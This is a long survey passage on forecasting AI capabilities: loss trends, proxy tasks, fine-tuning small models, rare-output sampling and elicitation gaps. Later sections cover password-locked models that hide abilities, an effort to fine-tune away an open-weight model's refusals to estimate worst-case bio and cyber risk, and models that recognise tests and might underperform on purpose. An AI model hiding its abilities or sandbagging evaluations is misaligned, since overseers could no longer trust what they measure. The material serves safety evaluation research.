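The forecast doesn't include a date either, and one is hard to supply because the loss recently began falling much faster. In METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

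A possible explanation is that OpenAI was catching up on delayed pretraining work. Mowshowitz reads the data as showing little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, when progress came mostly from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The loss then improved from GPT-5.3 onward. If OpenAI made several years' worth of pretraining improvements at once, neither of METR's two slopes would reliably predict the next few years. The average over the whole period might be better. The loss fell by 0.23 in the roughly four years between GPT-3.5 and the model with a loss of 0.76, or about 0.058 a year.

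| Assumed yearly fall in loss | Time from 0.76 to 0.70 | Time from 0.76 to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 (before February 2026) | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.058 (average since GPT-3.5) | 1.0 years | 1.4 years |
| 0.156 (since February 2026) | 5 months | 6 months |

The catch-up explanation is plausible, but the published losses can't confirm it because they don't show how much compute or research went into each model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same plot against training compute, which would help separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. If better methods account for most of the fall in loss and AI is helping to find them, the fast pace could last. OpenAI thinks AI could conceivably produce a sudden surge of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

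Part of the acceleration may also come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz relays a concern that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI adopted with GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 did would have a loss per token of 0.96 instead of 0.91. That difference equals more than two years of progress at the earlier pace, so an uncorrected change could hide real improvement before 2026 and make the later fall look more sudden than it was.

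Another objection is that recent models may have trained on more code, which would lower their loss on code without making them more capable in general. Evidence from other developers' models weakens this objection. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix, and found that the three losses correlated strongly. However, OpenAI may have shifted its training data further toward code than these developers did.

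### Equal loss and unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI in December with Anthropic's loss history. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) accepts that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but objects that this loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. OpenAI's models show how much models with equal loss can differ after that later training.

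Faisal reports the figures Kaplan used, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Epoch's public index gives nearly the same results.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the index | Epoch's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 | 137.6 |

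The losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 differ by at most 0.002, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's version of the index and 18 points higher on Epoch's. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of the three but scores well below o3, so a forecaster who ranked the four models by loss would have wrongly named GPT-4.5 the most capable.

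Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower limit on a model's abilities but no upper limit. A low loss is therefore a reason to expect a strong model, which fits the table, where the model with the lowest loss beat GPT-4o, the only one of the other three without reasoning training. For safety, though, a developer usually needs to know the upper limit, and an unchanged loss is no evidence that the next model will lack a dangerous ability.

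The published loss values can't yet be compared between companies either. Anthropic and OpenAI each measured loss on their own data and in their own units, so a loss of 0.70 at OpenAI has no known equivalent at Anthropic. Only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

Ivanov used the same 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to estimate how much ability changes over time at a fixed loss. The estimate comes from a linear formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. At equal loss, models released a year later scored 6.9 points higher (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The open-weight frontier as a whole rose by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%).

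A forecaster could use this as a correction, adding about 7 points for each year between two models with the same loss. But the correction is an average over models that were all already reasoning models. The gain from GPT-4o to o3 took eleven months and equalled about three years of such corrections. Epoch AI also finds some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively than others do, so part of the 6.9 points may come from that tuning. Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to closed models, especially if a limit on loss pushed developers to look harder for gains elsewhere.

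### How a smooth index can hide a jump

An overall index can rise steadily while one ability improves sharply. Suppose an index is the plain average of 40 benchmarks. A new model improves by one point on 39 of them and goes from 10% to 80% on the last, which tests whether it can break into computer systems. The average rises by 2.7 points. A model that improved by 2.7 points on every benchmark would raise the average by the same amount, so someone watching only the index couldn't tell the two models apart.

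The ECI gives each model a single ability score, though its method is more sophisticated than averaging. When a model does much better on one benchmark than its other results imply, the fit treats most of the difference as error. Claude Fable 5 scored only 0.8 points above the previous best model on the index, well within the margin of error. But Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model of the same class, was well ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws.

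Epoch's tests show that trends can differ between kinds of task. The three measures that accelerated when reasoning models arrived focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers automatically and developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning. A fourth measure, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers haven't trained models for these conditions. However, it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

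The agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is therefore weaker evidence of a general acceleration than it seems. Epoch AI found that growth in both sped up in 2024: the ECI's rose from about 8 to 15 points a year, and the time horizon's increased by 40%. But measures that rely on similar tasks tend to move together, even if other abilities improve more slowly.

Forecasters can reduce the problem by tracking a separate trend for each important domain, such as computer security or biology. Each trend is then based on fewer benchmarks and is noisier, and someone has to choose the domains in advance. A model needs results from only four benchmarks to get an ECI score, so it could rank near the top of the index without anyone having tested it on computer security, for example.

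## Experiments with proxy tasks, fine-tuned small models and rare successes

Often no existing model shows the abilities developers most want to forecast, so there is no trend to extend. Researchers have tried to measure hidden progress toward such abilities by testing weak models on easier tasks, training them briefly on the hard task, and letting them attempt it thousands of times.

### Choosing proxy tasks

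A proxy task is an easier or cheaper task whose results help predict performance on the task of interest. In *Predictable Emergent Abilities of LLMs*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2024) looked for proxies for tool use, the ability to operate external software such as a search engine. They started with 42 candidate proxies for performance on T-Eval, a tool-use benchmark.

The researchers first checked how relevant each candidate task was to T-Eval. Using scores from 17 chat models and their base models, they measured how often the task and T-Eval ranked two models in the same order. The results depended heavily on which models they included. When they repeated the calculation with ten randomly chosen models, only about six of the top ten tasks matched the original list.

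They then checked robustness by training eight small models with 1.8 billion parameters each. Three used the same text in different orders, and five used different text collections. Scores on a useful proxy task should vary much more with the choice of text than with its order, so the team divided the variance of the scores in the second group by the variance in the first. The ratio for C3, a Chinese reading test, was 57. Some of the published ratios are wrong. For CMNLI, a Chinese test of logical inference, the scores printed in the paper give a ratio of about 67, not the reported 2.9.

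A proxy task has to require the same skills as the target task, yet be easy enough for a weak model to score on. These requirements conflict. Programming and math tests were among the best matches for tool use, but small models can barely do those either. The team settled on six multiple-choice tests, but the models scored close to chance on four of them. Most of the useful signal probably came from the other two, C3 and a test of Chinese idioms.

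A weighted average of the six proxies ordered nine of ten pairs of models the same way T-Eval did, while training loss got six right. However, six of the ten pairs compared a model trained on 3.6 trillion tokens with one trained on 500 billion, which makes the result less impressive.

*Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges*, by Zhang, Yan and colleagues, reported a larger and fairer test in 2026. The team trained six models at each of two sizes, all on 3.6 trillion tokens. The models of each size differed in how the team had filtered the text and in how the learning rate fell near the end of training. At four checkpoints, the team used the proxies to predict how the models would rank on T-Eval after fine-tuning on examples of tool use.

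| Tokens seen so far | Pairs not correctly ordered, 1.8 billion parameters | Pairs not correctly ordered, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 trillion | 5 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| 2.4 trillion | 5 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| 3.2 trillion | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| 3.6 trillion | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

These counts understate the accuracy of the early forecasts, because three of the 15 pairs were ties at the first two checkpoints, when models trained on the same text still had identical scores. After only 14% of the training, the proxies correctly ordered all 12 of the other pairs at the larger size and 10 at the smaller. The nearly perfect forecasts in the last row came after pretraining had ended, so they predicted only the effect of fine-tuning. Ranking the models by loss got 6 pairs wrong at the smaller size and 8 at the larger, about as many as random guessing would.

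These forecasts rank similar models against each other, so a developer could use them to predict which of several training plans will produce the best tool user. They don't predict when tool use will appear or how strong it will be. The developer must also name the ability in advance, and the method can't anticipate one that no model has yet shown, because it needs target scores from existing models to measure relevance.

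### When a proxy misses the bottleneck

Strong models do better than weak ones on almost every test, so scores on two tests can be closely correlated across released models even if the tests require different skills. The correlation breaks down when a developer changes something that affects only one of the scores.

Suppose that using a tool requires a model to choose the right tool and then write a command in exactly the right format. A forecaster uses a quiz about which tool suits which job as the proxy. In this invented example, the two steps succeed independently:

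| Model | Chooses the right tool (the quiz) | Writes a valid command | Completes the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| Larger | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Larger, trained on more computer code | 90% | 80% | 72% |

The quiz score nearly doubles between the first two models, which would give a false alarm. It doesn't change between the second and third, so the forecaster would miss the real jump. The quiz shares the task's subject and vocabulary, but the bottleneck is writing a valid command. A test of copying an unfamiliar format exactly would have been a better proxy, even if it never mentioned tools.

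Combining several proxies helps if they fail in different ways. When Zhang and colleagues compared three methods of selecting training text in 2024, none of the six proxies alone ranked the resulting models correctly. C3, for example, ranked the second-best model last. But if none of the proxies tests the bottleneck skill, averaging them won't reveal it.

Another approach is to decide which skills a task requires, then test for them. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues designed short tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability, which they think AI agents need for long tasks. Scores on their adaptability test, which borrows from developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. Their predictions of agents' SWE-bench scores were correct but had large error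 bars. Generally stronger agents could score higher on both tests, so the correlation doesn't establish that adaptability is what limits performance on SWE-bench. A stronger test would be to improve an agent's adaptability alone and see whether its SWE-bench score rises.

### Scoring a model on an expert's solution

A forecaster can also keep the hard task but use an easier measure of performance. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave models a problem together with a written solution and measured how well they predicted each token of the solution. A model that can't solve the problem may still predict the right next step when given the earlier ones.

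The team calculated ten statistics for each token, such as whether the expert's token was among the model's five most likely choices. The team then averaged each statistic in eight ways, some of which gave more weight to rare tokens or to points where the model was uncertain. This produced 80 measures without the model having to write an answer.

The researchers used a weighted combination of these measures to rank 18 reasoning models on difficult tests of science, math and programming. They chose the weights using other tests and some of the models. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true rankings, compared with 0.36 for rankings by loss on web text. The best single measure selected the same way reached only 0.54, and which measure worked best varied between experiments.

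They also forecast how a 7-billion-parameter model would score at the end of pretraining, using checkpoints from the first eighteenth of the run. The new method's average error across ten multiple-choice benchmarks was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. But it was the most accurate method on only five of the ten, and on one of the others it missed by 6.9 points while the compute forecast was almost exact.

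Patel and colleagues extrapolated a long way, 18-fold, but only to later training of the same model, not to a larger one. They didn't test the method on hard reasoning problems or on agents. The forecaster must also name the ability and obtain written solutions. This is easy for exam questions, but nobody could write the solutions for an ability that would surprise human experts.

### Fine-tuning small models

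*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a forecaster can predict the point at which an ability will emerge using only models that don't have it yet. The researchers fine-tuned weak models on examples of a task and found that the ability emerged at a higher pretraining loss, meaning in weaker models, than when models only saw a few examples in a prompt. Fine-tuning on more examples moved the point of emergence to even weaker models.

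They described each score with a line that is flat and then rises:

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, A is the steepness of the rise, and E is the loss at which the rise begins. They then assumed that E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

The team estimated the constants k, α and C by fitting both formulas to the results of many fine-tuning runs. To forecast when models will succeed without fine-tuning, they set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt.

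Suppose models start to succeed at a loss of 2.1 after fine-tuning on 6,400 examples, 2.0 after 1,600 and 1.9 after 400. Each time the number of examples falls to a quarter, the threshold falls by 0.1. If α is 1, the threshold keeps falling at this rate and reaches 1.6 for a prompt with about six examples. The forecaster can calculate this without a model that has reached a loss of 1.6.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a series of open models. They made forecasts from checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and checked them against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true threshold in loss. By leaving out the later 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, they found how far ahead the method worked:

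| Task | Extra training compute that a successful forecast covered |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school math) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

If training compute grows fivefold a year, these leads amount to 5 to 11 months, which would be long enough to prepare tests and some safeguards. OpenAI's programming forecast for GPT-4 covered a thousandfold increase in compute, but only for problems that its small models sometimes solved.

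The tolerance of 0.1 is generous for such short leads. In a separate forecast for Meta's LLaMA 2 models, the team equated a 0.15 fall in loss with an increase from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. At that rate, a fall of 0.1 corresponds to nearly a threefold increase in size. The increase would be less for the smaller OpenLLaMA models, whose loss falls faster as they grow, and many forecasts were off by much less than 0.1. Still, a forecast could pass the test with an error equal to much of its claimed lead.

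The LLaMA 2 forecast concerned APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The three LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16% of them. From fine-tuning experiments, the team predicted that models would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 billion to 500 billion). Nobody has tested this prediction. Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model is within the range, but the forecast assumes the same training text as LLaMA 2, and Meta trained Llama 3 on different text.

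This method requires someone to name the ability and collect hundreds or thousands of worked examples. For a dangerous ability, the collection itself would be a hazard. The researchers also expect fine-tuning to work less well for agents that must combine many skills. They don't know whether it speeds up learning that pretraining would have done later or brings out an ability the model already has. Developers also fine-tune finished models to find the most they can do, but this detects abilities rather than forecasting them.

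### Sampling until an attempt succeeds

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that fails a problem once may solve it on the thousandth attempt. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, used this randomness to measure very low success rates. Their procedure, PassUntil, has a model attempt a problem until it succeeds r times, usually once or twice. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They stopped after about 100,000 attempts if the model was still failing.

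These estimates tend to be too high because a lucky early success produces a high estimate. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the estimate with r = 1 averages about 7 in 1,000. Waiting for two successes reduces this average to about 2 in 1,000, and then using (r − 1)/(K − 1) as the estimate removes the bias.

The team assumed that the success rate P depends on the number of parameters N as

P = exp(−c·N^(−α))

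This kind of curve also produces apparent jumps in all-or-nothing scores, but PassUntil can measure its lowest part. The researchers trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the success rates of a model with 2.4 billion. In the forecasts below, they fitted a separate curve to each problem and used the loss on the correct answer for problems that small models almost never solved.

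| Task | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate | Error relative to the actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, models trained on code | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, models trained on code and text | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Date understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Naming a film from emojis | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The most accurate of these forecasts was partly lucky, since the same method missed by 2.9% on the same programming problems with the other series of models. All four are still useful, because the last two success rates would be hard to distinguish from zero with an ordinary test of a hundred questions. But the extrapolation is short, since the target model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest model in the fit and used about 2.6 times the compute, which is about seven months of progress if compute increases fivefold a year.

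Hu and colleagues tried eight other tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from examples. On five, success rates rose faster and faster relative to the formula, so a forecast from the smallest models would have been too low. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, leaving too few points to judge the shape of the curve.

This acceleration might occur if a network has more than one way of solving a problem. A crude method could account for nearly all the successes of small models, while a better method starts out weaker but improves faster with size. The early data would then show only the crude method. Hu and colleagues found that a formula assuming two methods fitted the accelerating curves well, but they fitted it after seeing the curves and did not use it to make predictions. They warn that an even stronger method, undetectable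 in small models, could become dominant in larger ones.

PassUntil needs a named task and a quick way of checking each answer. Computer programs can be checked quickly, but nobody could check 100,000 plans for a laboratory experiment by hand. PassUntil also doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, because guessing produces far more correct answers than the slight ability the method is meant to detect.

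### From a small test to a million queries

Rare outputs also matter for a finished model, because people use it far more often than testers do. Suppose that each query has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful output. The chance of seeing at least one in 100 tests is

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

If a model produces a certain kind of output about once in every 1,000 queries, testers who run 100 queries would miss it about nine times out of ten, yet a million queries would produce about 1,000 such outputs. The testers would need about 3,000 queries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

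Some real queries are more likely than others to elicit a given behavior, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it will show that behavior. A query may never elicit the behavior in ordinary tests and still have a measurable one-in-a-million chance of doing so. The forecaster has to estimate the highest elicitation probability among the many queries that users will send.

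The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the worst flood in a century. For many distributions, the extreme end has one of a few standard shapes, so a forecaster can extend it without knowing the shape of the rest. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line to them:

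log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because high scores are rare. Setting the share to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the forecast score for the riskiest of n queries, ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which is then converted back into a probability. The line implies that −log p shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in the number of queries.

Imagine a test of 1,000 queries in which the riskiest 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the riskiest single query has a probability of 1 in 10,000. On a base-10 scale, −log p has fallen from 6 to 4, a reduction of one third. Repeating that reduction gives the lower rows of this table:

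| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

Testers who read one answer to each of their 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. But 100,000 queries would probably include one that produces a bad answer about once in 60 attempts. Someone who found that query and repeated it 100 times would have an 81% chance of getting at least one bad answer.

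To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured the probability that Claude models would give a particular harmful answer. They fitted a line to the top ten scores in test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to predict the highest probability among 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

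The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Developers should therefore treat a reassuring forecast with caution, especially since the line is fitted to only ten data points.

The probability of one exact answer is also only a rough measure of danger, because a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller but more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term anywhere in them. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether at least one query would succeed more than half the time.

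The longest extrapolations covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries, but they haven't checked this, because measuring the true risk would require generating that many. They assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers, which wouldn't hold for an attacker who studies the model and adapts.

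This method extrapolates to more uses of a model, not to larger models, and it applies only after the model exists. Testers must also decide which answers count as harmful before they can measure the probability of those answers. In the experiments on dangerous substances, the model already had the knowledge, but its training to refuse usually kept it from answering. The method forecast how often that refusal would fail, so it would not have revealed an ability that the testers didn't know to look for.

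## Elicitation experiments: how far tests understate a model

Once a model exists, testers can test it directly instead of extrapolating from smaller ones, but a low score can still mislead them. It shows only that the model failed with the prompt, tools and time they gave it, and someone who tries harder after release may get much better performance from the same weights. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance, and the elicitation gap is the difference between what the model did in a test and what people can get it to do.

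*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it answers a representative set of questions well. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt can't supply the ability itself, so it could ask the model to translate French words as a professional would, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary. Testers would therefore have to rule out every reasonable prompt to prove that a model lacks a capability.

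### What testers can change

Testers can most easily change the prompt, for example by adding a few solved problems. They can also give the model tools, such as a web browser, and a scaffold, which is software that runs the model in a loop, passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. They can allow more computation per attempt, so that the model can reason for longer and check its work. They can let it try repeatedly, which helps a lot if someone can recognize a success. Finally, they can fine-tune it, which changes its weights.

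A published score therefore measures the model and the test setup together. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR showed in 2024 that on some agent tasks, the elicitation method affected results much more than the model version did. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) points out that this also affects forecasts. If one team tests an older model with basic agent software and another tests a newer model with better software, a line through the two scores reflects progress in both models and software. METR treats its time horizons as reasonable lower bounds for this reason.

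### Gains expressed as training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared these levers using other researchers' published results. Five points on one benchmark may be worth more than five on another, so they converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain:

gain = C′/C

Here C is the training compute of the improved model, and C′ is the compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach the same score. For example, researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On some benchmarks it beat GPT-3, which used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those benchmarks was more than 20.

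| Lever | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A few solved problems in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on factual, math and date questions | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Agent software | An agent that plans and learns from its mistakes | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 times |
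| Repeated attempts | A second model picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a math test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning | Extra training on carefully cleaned science and math text | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on math tests | 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the gains that Davidson and colleagues estimated were above 5, and many were above 20. If training compute for the largest models grows fivefold a year, a gain of 5 equals one year of that growth and a gain of 20 equals nearly two. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, so people who couldn't afford to train such a model could still improve one.

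These figures are rough, and Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single one. They took them from the papers that introduced each technique, and researchers tend to publish the tests on which their technique helps. The gains can be very narrow. The training that taught OpenAI's InstructGPT to follow instructions improved its performance at that task as much as multiplying compute by more than 3,900 would have, but it didn't help on many other language tests. It is also unclear how gains combine. Two techniques worth a factor of 5 each would be worth 25 together if their effects multiplied, but hardly more than 5 if they fixed the same weakness.

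Developers have since built much of this into the models, above all by training them to reason step by step. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* used the same measure to estimate the effect of that change. It found that OpenAI's o1 improved on GPT-4o on hard science questions by about as much as a ninefold increase in training compute would have. Across the model pairs and tests it examined, the central estimate was about tenfold, with a range from 1 to 100. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, roughly half of the gain came from the training and half from letting the model think for longer. Because the two effects multiply, each half of a tenfold gain is a factor of about 3.2. A tester who ran that model with extended thinking switched off would have understated its capabilities by the equivalent of about nine months of growth in training compute.

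The gain depended heavily on the task. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and Epoch AI says it's hard to predict how much reasoning will help on a particular benchmark. So a developer can't add a standard correction to every score.

Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer" instead, in which developers apply safeguards at a lower level of capability than the one they consider dangerous. A developer that expected later improvements equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute could estimate what a model trained with that much compute would be able to do, and prepare for that. But the developer would then be forecasting again rather than measuring a finished model, with the uncertainty that comes from extrapolating a curve.

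### Larger budgets for the same test

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, directly measured how much test results depend on the computation a model uses when it runs. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven difficult benchmarks. They let each model use far more tokens than usual, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and from 1 million to 10 million for FrontierMath. They also summarized a model's earlier work when the record grew too long, and allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt.

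Scores on both tests kept improving well beyond the usual token budgets, as did scores on cybersecurity and command-line tasks. Extra tokens helped less on some other benchmarks. Allowing repeated submissions helped on all five benchmarks where the team studied it, even when the model got no feedback on whether its last answer was right.

Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. A fixed budget can therefore understate each new model by more than it understated the last. Suppose an older model scores 20% at the usual budget and 30% at a hundred times that budget, while its successor scores 30% and 65%. A forecaster who only sees results at the usual budget will record an improvement of 10 points instead of 35. The forecaster could still get the trend right if the gap between budgets were the same for every model,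 but a growing gap leads them to underestimate the rate of improvement as well as each model's capability.

McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, so their results are a lower limit on what these models can do. But they also gave the model an advantage in half of the main experiment and all of the cybersecurity tests, where it learned whether it had succeeded and could keep trying. That is realistic for someone breaking into a computer, but much less so for someone planning a laboratory experiment, where each check could take weeks.

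### Models with a known hidden ability

In all of these comparisons, the model's true limit is unknown, so nobody can say how much ability the tests still miss. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. They fine-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, using the score with the password as the measure of how much there was to recover.

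Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving math problems. MMLU's multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Training on one locked subject usually recovered performance in other locked subjects too, even when each had its own password. This is encouraging for testers, who rarely have demonstrations of everything they're worried about. But training on a subject that wasn't locked did little to recover performance in the locked ones.

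Fine-tuning worked less well when the demonstrations were poor. Training on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama's level but often left them far below the level that the password unlocked, however many answers the researchers used. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that their result weakens the conclusions of such tests. The same problem would arise with any ability that exceeds what human experts can demonstrate. When the task was to explain what is wrong with a piece of code, fine-tuning never reached the unlocked level, even with good demonstrations. The researchers think this is because the model couldn't imitate their reference explanations well.

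Without demonstrations, testers can still use reinforcement learning if they can recognize a good answer. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems per round, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and code criticism, but only if the locked model already gave some good answers. It did worse in math because the locked model imitated a model so weak that training found few correct solutions to reward. If a model solves one problem in 10,000, about 94% of rounds will contain no correct answer, and the procedure will train the model on 64 wrong ones.

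These experiments probably make elicitation look easier than it is. The testers knew which ability they were looking for. A password is also a simple switch, and the researchers had trained the models to be good at the hidden task, which may have made the ability unusually easy to recover. In a small-scale comparison, models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned it afterward.

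### Fine-tuning toward the worst case

Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have the strongest reason to try fine-tuning before release, because users can retrain the model however they like and the developer can't withdraw it. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, specialized data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but can't train a comparable model from scratch.

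They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, which reduced refusals to almost zero without making the model less capable. They then gave it a web browser and trained it on specialist biology problems. The effect was largest on a set of long-form questions about biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

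The same effort helped very little in cybersecurity. Wallace's team trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles, but its score on professional-level puzzles rose only slightly, within the margin of error. It never succeeded in simulated computer networks without hints. Browsing rarely helped, and removing refusals couldn't, because the original model hadn't been refusing these tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach.

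Several techniques that produced large gains in Davidson's survey had almost no effect here. Taking the most common of several answers didn't improve the biology scores. In cybersecurity, neither training on a stronger model's successful solutions nor letting the model choose among several possible next steps added more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts had more potential, but the team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public source code for flaws, but probably not when trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

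OpenAI compared the results with its o3 model, which it had already judged to be below the "High" risk level in its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. It roughly matched o3 on tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the model did not reach High in either area, even after this training (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

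This is much better evidence than a test of the released version alone, but "worst case" is too strong a name for it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used basic agent software and fairly small training sets, and that further pretraining on the biology text OpenAI had filtered out might have helped. They studied two areas chosen in advance, and they say the model may have unintended effects in areas they didn't measure. An attacker can also apply techniques invented after 2025 to the same weights.

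### Models that recognize a test

A model may also underperform on a test deliberately. To do so only on certain kinds of test, it would need to recognize which kind it was taking. In a November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor describe using AI agents to examine 19 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

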